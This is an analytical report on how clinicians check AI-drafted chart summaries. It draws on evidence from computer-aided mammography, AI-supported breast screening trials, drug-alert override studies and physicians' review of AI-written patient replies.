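Wharton Human AI Research describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which an AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet radiologists with access to it did no better on average than those without. Those with access gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that its output was often based on the same information they had.

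Checking a chart summary differs from both tasks because a clinician can usually find the answer, such as the dose a patient takes, by opening the chart. A recruiter cannot learn how good a candidate is at mathematics just by putting in more effort. Dell'Acqua's formal model, in which effort always leads to the right answer, therefore fits chart summaries better than it fits the experiment. Reviewing a draft against the chart should seldom make it worse, but reviewing it from memory might, so a hospital should also compare its reviewed summaries with the unreviewed drafts.

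### How well this fits clinicians

Hospitals don't normally pay clinicians for each correct summary or error caught, so the contracting paradox doesn't literally apply. Salaried doctors earn the same whether or not they check a summary. Their reasons to check are professional duty, concern for the patient, reputation and fear of a lawsuit.

The stakes could be much higher than in Lijo's example. If the average missed error caused a loss of 100 hours instead of ten, q† would fall to about 0.08%, and a calibrated reviewer would spend 12 minutes on each draft even at a 1% error rate. Some errors, such as a cancer that nobody follows up, are much worse than that. Checking may remain worthwhile for the patient long after a busy doctor has stopped doing it.

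But the person who signs bears few of these consequences. If the discharge summary omits the lung nodule, the patient suffers the delay, and the family doctor or a cancer clinic has to deal with it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, use a theoretical model to show that this mismatch is enough to cause under-checking, even without psychological bias. Workers in the model choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify its output. Access to AI can make them less valuable to their institution, but only if they and the institution value success, failure or effort differently. Small differences in how well workers verify can also determine whether they check carefully or not at all.

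A clinician's time is also worth more during a shift than later. When the hospitalist with 18 patients spends a minute checking, one of those patients loses that minute. If a minute on the ward is worth three minutes of someone else's time later, κ and R effectively triple, and q† rises from 0.85% to 2.6%. The same doctor, with the same beliefs and conscience, would then check less on a busy day than on a quiet one.

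Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. No AI was involved, and an invalid patent is a different kind of harm from a missed nodule, but the examiners' professional duty did not fully prevent their checking from getting worse when they had less time.

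### Rational under-checking and over-trust

A reviewer can check too little because they think errors are rarer than they are (over-trust), or because most of the harm from a missed error falls on other people (rational under-checking). If a reviewer estimates the error rate accurately, weighs the harm to everyone against the effort of checking, and still checks very little, making them check more would waste time.

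Over-trust and rational under-checking can look identical. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is p, and who cares about c′ minutes of the cost of a missed error, checks for

V = κ ln[p(c′ − R)/κ]

minutes, or not at all if this is negative. Dividing p by ten has the same effect as dividing c′ − R by ten. A doctor who knows the true error rate but cares about only 69 of the 600 minutes would produce exactly the figures in the over-trusting columns of the earlier table. A hospital therefore can't tell which problem it has from checking times or catch rates. It could ask its clinicians how often they think the drafts are wrong, or tell them the true rate and see whether they check more.

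Telling doctors the true error rate should help those who over-trust the summarizer, but it wouldn't change how much a doctor who already knows the rate checks. That doctor would check more if they faced consequences for missed errors, or if checking were quicker, which also helps with over-trust. In the example, halving κ halves q† and, where reviewers still check, halves the number of errors they let through.

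Better AI does not always lead to over-trust. The radiologists in Moehring's study gave the AI too little weight, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The same people made less effort when the AI was confident, so people can distrust an AI's answers and still work less when it offers one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise distinguishes workers' misjudgment of the AI from its actual accuracy, and treats that misjudgment as a factor in whether a better AI improves the final result.

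Chart summaries encourage over-trust because clinicians rarely learn about the errors they miss. Suppose a reviewer starts with the correct belief that 3% of drafts contain an error. Under the example's assumptions, they catch 72% of the errors. If they assume they caught every error, they estimate the rate at about 2.2%. They then check less, catch 61%, and lower their estimate again. After seven such revisions they stop checking, and all 30 errors in every 1,000 drafts get through, instead of the 8.5 they missed at first.

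Under these assumptions, the spiral continues until reviewers stop checking whenever the true error rate is below four times q†, or about 3.4%. At an error rate of 10%, the spiral settles almost at once, with a catch rate only slightly below the calibrated rate. Complaints and calls from colleagues would slow the spiral, but a nodule missing from a summary may prompt neither for a year.

A clinician working alone could hardly avoid this. As Lijo calculates, a clinician would have to fully check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. A hospitalist who signs four discharge summaries a shift would have to fully check every one for 88 shifts to learn that checking was unnecessary, and might have to start again when the hospital updated the model.

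## Evidence from computer-aided reading of mammograms

Many of the cancers that radiologists overlook in breast screening come to light within a few years, which provides a record of what they missed. A hospitalist reading discharge summaries has no such record. Radiologists have worked with imperfect software since the late 1990s, and early studies suggest that they miss some cancers because the software has not marked them. In a large recent trial, radiologists with a better program still detected more cancers overall.

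### False marks and missing marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyzes a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks spots that might be cancer. Radiologists should study the image first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Older programs produced many false marks. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, estimate that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, radiologists had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found.

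A false mark can lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman, which is a commission error. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist may take the missing mark to mean the mammogram is normal and send the patient home, which is an omission error. The unmarked cancer is like the lung nodule missing from the chart summary.

It can be reasonable for a radiologist to treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer. Suppose the software leaves 10% of cancers and 30% of normal mammograms unmarked, which is close to the published figures for one early program. An unmarked mammogram is then about a third as likely as the average one to show cancer, while a marked one is only 1.3 times as likely. A missing mark is therefore more informative than a mark, but a radiologist who relies on missing marks will miss the cancers that the software missed.

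### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this with 60 sets of mammograms, half from women with cancer (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Of the 30 cancer cases, the CAD software had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty British film readers, mostly radiologists and radiographers, judged the cases with CAD. They caught so few cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it.

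| | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD caught unmarked cancers less than half as often as readers without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the CAD group did slightly worse even on cancers with correct marks, which should have helped them. Readers in the CAD group may have been more reluctant to recall patients. That reluctance probably explains only part of the result, since the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

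Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching sooner when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Both could happen with a chart summary. A clinician might never open the scan report, or might see the nodule in it and assume somebody had already dealt with it because the draft didn't mention it.

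The readers in the CAD group also failed to notice how bad the software's output was. It missed two thirds of the cancers in this test, compared with about a third in an earlier trial where they had used the same program. Only ten readers answered a questionnaire afterward, of whom four thought it had missed the same proportion as before and five had found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial. Clinicians could be just as slow to notice that an update had made their summarizer worse.

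In that earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without CAD. CAD made no significant difference on average, but it may have had opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that CAD helped readers who were less skilled at telling cancers from normal cases and hindered those who were more skilled.

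### CAD in routine screening

US radiologists adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) quickly after the Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 and Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

Seven facilities in three states installed computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Afterward they recalled 12.8% of women without cancer, up from 9.8%, and performed about 20% more biopsies, but still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers they detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The main harm at these facilities seems to have come from CAD marking areas that weren't cancer, rather than from it failing to mark cancers.

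Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists had read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and recalled almost the same share of healthy women. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so unfamiliarity with the software doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

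More worryingly, 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Differences in skill between radiologists can't explain this, but differences between workplaces might, because CAD was available at some sites and not others. These radiologists also read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, which doesn't show whether the additional misses were cancers that the software had left unmarked.

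### When newer AI is wrong

Newer systems can rate a whole mammogram, so they can give wrong ratings as well as wrong marks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting them. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

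| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions may exaggerate the harm from bad advice, because correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists score higher than they would have with none. Suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product.

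False marks on brain scans had a similar effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, though only nine readers took part.

In both experiments, readers had a specific wrong statement to accept or reject, as a clinician does with a fabricated appointment. *The message matters* (2024) examined a situation closer to an omission. In four laboratory experiments, participants searched mammograms for rare cancers, aided by short messages from a CAD system. They missed more cancers when no message appeared or when the message advised against recall. They relied on the system more when it displayed a message for every image than when it did so only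 for suspected cancers. An explicit all-clear may therefore be more misleading than a missing mark, and a fluent summary with no visible gaps may be more like the all-clear.

AI can also make radiologists faster and more reluctant to recall women for further tests. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists detected 7% fewer cancers with AI support, while specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%. The test set contained far more cancers than a screening clinic would see, so the balance between these effects could differ in practice.

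*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. They may have felt reassured without looking at the image again.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed fewer cancers overall when they had to search the image before seeing the computer-aided detection (CAD) marks than when the marks appeared immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. But when they searched first, they missed 11% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, compared with 6% when the marks appeared immediately.

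### The Swedish trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a Swedish trial that used this order with modern AI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. Marks were available only for scores of 8 or more, and radiologists turned them on after completing their own reading.

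The scores separated the mammograms very well. These are the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per mammogram | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reading therefore went to the 7% of mammograms that contained 85% of the cancers the group's radiologists found. The researchers also expected the scores to influence how radiologists read. Evans and colleagues found in a working clinic that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. A low score makes radiologists more reluctant to recall a woman, which prevents false alarms, and few cancers are missed as a result because hardly any of these women have cancer. A high score makes radiologists more willing to recall. Hernström,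 Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this influence "a beneficial bias".

The radiologists did not always follow the AI. It placed 1.2% of mammograms in an extra-high-risk group, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The radiologists with AI found 338 cancers instead of 262, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765) and 44% fewer readings.

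Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better guide to what the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12% fewer. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial gives good evidence that AI with fewer readings did not do much worse than two radiologists, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers. One center did all the reading, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

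Other screening programs have also reported finding more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), detection rose with the use of AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany. Neither comparison was randomized. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) advises against averaging the main prospective trials because they were designed to answer different questions. For instance, one replaced a radiologist with AI, while another gave AI support to radiologists reading alone.

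### Better totals can hide worse checking

More cancers found does not mean that radiologists caught more of the AI's misses. Let s be the share of cancers that the software flags, m the share of flagged cancers that radiologists recall, and u the share of unflagged cancers that they recall. The total share they detect is

D = s·m + (1 − s)·u.

For chart summaries, the counterpart of u is the catch rate.

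Suppose the software flags 80% of cancers. Without it, radiologists would catch 80% of those cancers and 50% of the others, or 74% of all cancers. With it, they catch 90% of the flagged cancers but only 25% of the others. The total rises to 77%, even though they catch half as many of the cancers the software misses. If a better program flags 90% of cancers and radiologists still catch 90% of the flagged cancers and 25% of the others, the total rises to 83.5%.

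When the software correctly marks 80% of cancers, each percentage point gained in radiologists' detection of marked cancers makes up for four points lost on unmarked ones. In Alberdi's test set, where the software had correctly marked only a third of the cancers, each point gained would have made up for half a point lost. This could explain why the older software did harm in the laboratory while newer AI improves results in the clinic, even if radiologists are just as inclined as before to assume that an unmarked area is free of cancer.

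The Swedish trial shows how little the total can depend on u. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found 208 cancers with a score of 10 in the AI group and 203 cancers in total in the control group, which was almost the same size. If radiologists had missed every cancer with a lower score in the AI group, they would still have found about as many cancers there as in the control group.

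Nobody knows whether the AI group's radiologists caught fewer of these low-score cancers than they would have without AI, because the researchers never ran the AI on the control group's mammograms. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms and reanalyze them with newer software. If they scored the control group's mammograms too, they could compare the share of low-score cancers that radiologists found in each group. Most trials leave the same question open because they report cancers found, false alarms and workload without separating the cancers that the AI missed.

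The trial provides some indirect evidence about complacency over time. After 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists with AI had found 20% more cancers than the control group, and by the end of the trial they had found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps coming to trust it more. Any complacency did not cancel out the benefit over 20 months, but it could have grown for low-score mammograms, which contain so few cancers that missing more of them would barely change the total. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much.

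The share of the AI's misses that radiologists catch can also fall without any change in how radiologists work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) applied two versions of the AI to past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure stayed at about 45%. The newer version therefore missed fewer of the cancers that radiologists find, so radiologists would catch a smaller share of its remaining misses.

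If a quarter of all cancers are interval cancers, these figures imply that radiologists had found 41% of the cancers that the old version scored below 10, and 26% of those that the new version scored below 10. The mammograms and the radiologists' decisions were the same in both cases, so the rate fell only because the cancers that the better AI scored below 10 were harder for people to find.

### How far this applies to chart summaries

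A radiologist looks at the whole image whether or not the software has marked anything, but a clinician usually starts with the summary and may never open the chart. The equivalent in mammography would be a radiologist who saw only the spots that the AI had marked. If the clinician doesn't open the chart, u is close to zero for omissions unless they remember the patient. Reading the chart before the summary would be equivalent to the Swedish procedure but would save little time.

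The balance between benefit and harm also differs between CAD and summarizers. CAD gives radiologists a second chance to find a cancer they would have overlooked, so it can improve the result even if they sometimes trust it too much. A summary can help in the same way, by mentioning an old scan result that a hurried doctor would have missed. But a doctor may also read the summary instead of the chart, when reading the chart would have revealed everything important. Whether a better summarizer improves the result therefore depends on how thoroughly clinicians would have read the chart without it.

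Screening radiologists also have better conditions for this kind of checking than ward doctors. Eleven of the 16 in the Swedish trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and their main task while reading is to look for cancer. They are more like the full-time reviewer in the earlier example than the hospitalist with 18 patients. The trial's success is therefore weak evidence that a busy ward doctor would avoid complacency.

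Missed cancers are also much easier to count than missed errors in summaries. Gommers and colleagues could count interval cancers because doctors eventually diagnose them, but a hospital would have to compare signed summaries with the charts to find missed errors.

The most useful thing hospitals could copy from the trial is assigning effort by risk. If they had a score that predicted errors as well as the Swedish AI predicted cancer, they could have a second clinician check only the drafts most likely to contain a serious error. But such a score might be least useful for the errors that matter most. The AI in the mammography study gave more than half of interval cancers a score below 10, and a summarizer that overlooks a nodule may rate its own draft as low risk for the same reason it left the nodule out.

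## Alert fatigue and automatic error warnings

A hospital could also run a second program that compares each draft with the chart and flags suspected errors. The flags would show a busy clinician where to look, but they might not solve the problem of complacency. Hospitals have used automatic warnings about drug orders for more than 20 years, and clinicians dismiss most of them. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings, including true ones, after seeing many that did not matter.

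### Misuse and disuse

People become complacent when a machine is nearly always right and gives no warnings, and they develop alert fatigue when it warns too often. In both cases, they are adapting to how little of what they see needs action, either because few drafts contain errors or because few warnings matter.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) describes two failures in how people use automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation, commonly because of false alarms. The paper traces many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is.

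A clinician can both misuse and disuse the same warning program. If a draft summary leaves out a lung nodule and the program doesn't flag the omission, a doctor who concludes that nothing is missing is misusing the program, much like someone who trusts an unmarked mammogram. Disuse occurs when the program does flag the omission but the doctor closes the flag unread because the last ten were wrong, which also leaves the nodule out of the summary.

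False alarms are hard to avoid when the event being detected is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that drivers are almost never about to crash, so most collision warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate. An alarm can be worse than none. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

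### How often clinicians override drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If the software finds a possible problem, it usually interrupts with a pop-up alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Larger and newer studies of records found override rates near the top of that range or above it. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts per drug.

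Doctors and other prescribers at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023, as Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Most of these overrides were probably justified. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, so the severity of the reaction made hardly any difference. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default.

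### Overload or habit

Alert fatigue could come from overload, where clinicians can't pick out the useful warnings among so many, or from desensitization, where they respond less to any warning the more often they see it. Removing useless warnings should help if the cause is overload, but if it is desensitization, even accurate warnings will lose their effect.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software sent them drug alerts and reminders about care such as vaccinations. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number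 of patients they saw made no difference. If a clinician overrode a drug alert once, they overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time.

These results support the overload explanation. The evidence for desensitization was weaker. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had a response rate that peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

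*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found a similar association with alert volume. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney-related alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who received fewer. The first group may have had more patients with kidney disease and more reason to know when an alert didn't apply. However, reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of the overrides to be appropriate.

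Habit still seems to matter in people's accounts of alert fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognized an alert by its title or color and closed it without reading the rest, which one compared to playing whack-a-mole. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit tended to return. Bahner's students also became more vigilant after seeing their computer aid fail, but that experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasted.

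### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts matter. One doctor accepts those 50 and overrides the rest. Another accepts 50 at random, so only two or three of the alerts she accepts matter. Both doctors override 95% of alerts, but the first makes no mistakes and the second misses nearly all the alerts that matter.

The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* argues that an override does not necessarily indicate fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The clinician may know of an exception or may have seen the same message an hour earlier. The junior doctors in Newton's study said that an alert they overrode quickly could still be useful because it had prompted them to think.

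Researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to judge whether a sample of alert overrides was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 95%. That range is so wide that the kind of alert and the reviewers' criteria must account for much of it.

Even alerts classed as severe can be mostly false. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of anticoagulant.

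Harm is rarer still. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. It found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and harmless, and identified seven adverse drug events. These were more likely after inappropriate overrides, for which Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk. The objection is therefore right about the override rate, but some overrides do harm patients, and a hospital can find out how many only by checking what happened after each one.

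### Why better summaries make error flags less useful

The same difficulty would affect a program that flags errors in chart summaries. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, s the share of faulty drafts that the program flags, and f the share of sound drafts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are true is

se / [se + f(1 − e)].

Suppose the program flags 90% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones. For 10,000 drafts, this gives:

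| Drafts with an error | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The program performs equally well in every row, and only the summarizer improves. With that improvement, clinicians go from finding an error behind two of every three flags to closing about 55 false flags for each true one, so they learn to dismiss a warning that was once useful.

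To keep two thirds of the flags correct, the program's false alarm rate would have to fall along with the error rate, from 5% to about 0.45% when 1% of drafts contain an error, and to 0.045% when 0.1% do. Even a 5% rate per draft is hard to achieve if the program checks each statement separately. If false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per statement would falsely flag at least one statement in 64% of error-free drafts with 20 statements.

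The hospital could instead make the program flag only the drafts that look most suspicious. But if its scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, keeping two thirds of its flags correct would mean catching only 56% of faulty drafts at an error rate of 1%, and 22% at 0.1%. This would reduce alert fatigue, but more errors would pass without a flag, and a complacent clinician who took the missing flag as reassurance would sign them.

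How much this matters depends on what clinicians do with doubtful flags. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to warnings about as often as those warnings turn out to matter. If clinicians did so, and found no errors without a flag, they would correct 600 of the 1,000 errors in the table's first row, 14 of the 100 in the second and almost none of the ten in the third. The share of errors they corrected would fall from 60% to below 2%, but the number left uncorrected would also fall, from 400 to 86 to about 10.

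Responding in this way would be a mistake if checking a flag is quick. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes ten hours, so a flag with a 2% chance of being true justifies about ten minutes of checking. A clinician who can look up a flagged dose in two minutes should do so, even though the draft will nearly always be right. It would be hard to keep this up for 55 false flags in a row.

Clinicians may be less likely to accept flags for omissions than other warnings, even before alert fatigue sets in. The two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's flags each accepted fewer than a third, even though real omissions were common in those summaries.

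### Whether rarer or graded warnings help

Hospitals have tried to reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, with modest results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, a 2019 study, describes a Baltimore hospital that limited its drug interaction alerts to severe interactions. Among orders that set off a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 in five months, and the share that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The small rise may not mean that clinicians paid more attention, because they may always have accepted severe interaction alerts more often than the ones the hospital removed.

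Grading alerts by severity has stronger support. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but only because the software did not let them override those alerts.

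In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own software, which had a graded system of this kind, with Epic's. The old system showed the mildest warnings as text without interrupting anyone. In the hospital's version of Epic, every drug interaction alert interrupted the clinician, who could dismiss a whole batch with one click. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron et al., 2018) reports that interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, while acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

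Acceptance fell even for identical pairs of drugs, so the new alerts being less relevant on average can't fully explain the drop. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. When the hospital later hid the mildest alerts, the number of interruptions about drug interactions halved, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues think the timing and design of the alerts probably mattered more than their number. They also suggest that clinicians who have stopped trusting a system may not start again when it improves. If so, a hospital should adjust its error flags before it installs a better summarizer, so that clinicians don't learn to ignore them.

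Clinicians respond to some narrowly targeted alerts. In primary care practices that had screened out unimportant interaction warnings, they accepted 40% of the rest, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013). In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested machine-learning software in Taiwan that flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions, mostly because the patient's record lacked a matching diagnosis. Doctors accepted 56.55% of these alerts. But acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year before leveling off. Even rare alerts may lose some of their effect over time, though the fall could also be due to more doctors joining as the year went on. Accepting an alert often meant only adding the suggested diagnosis. Some members of the research team work for the software's developer.

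The most encouraging result comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Clinicians accepted about 63% of 2,361 alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break those drugs down, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before.

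Error flags would be harder to grade than drug alerts. A committee can decide in advance which pairs of drugs are dangerous, and a genetic test result is a fact about the patient, but a flag on a summary is a program's guess about one sentence or one missing finding. Blocking the clinician from signing a flagged summary would guarantee attention, but with the program in the table and an error rate of 1%, about 85% of the blocked summaries would be correct. Interrupting only for the most dangerous errors would mean fewer interruptions, but those errors are also the rarest, so the program would need an even lower false alarm rate for most interruptions to be for real errors.

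## What clinicians catch and miss in AI-written clinical text

Checking gauges, mammograms and drug alerts differs from correcting a page of prose. A few recent studies have looked at clinicians working with AI-written replies to patients, hospital course summaries and notes of conversations. They show that clinicians leave errors in such text, some of them dangerous. None of the studies compared drafts with different error rates, so they don't establish whether clinicians miss a larger share of the errors when the text is more accurate.

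### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurement of a catch rate. In their experiment, described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

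At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Most of these errors should have been quick to check, because a physician could recognize them from the patient's message and general medical knowledge, without searching a long chart.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would misclassify these drafts.

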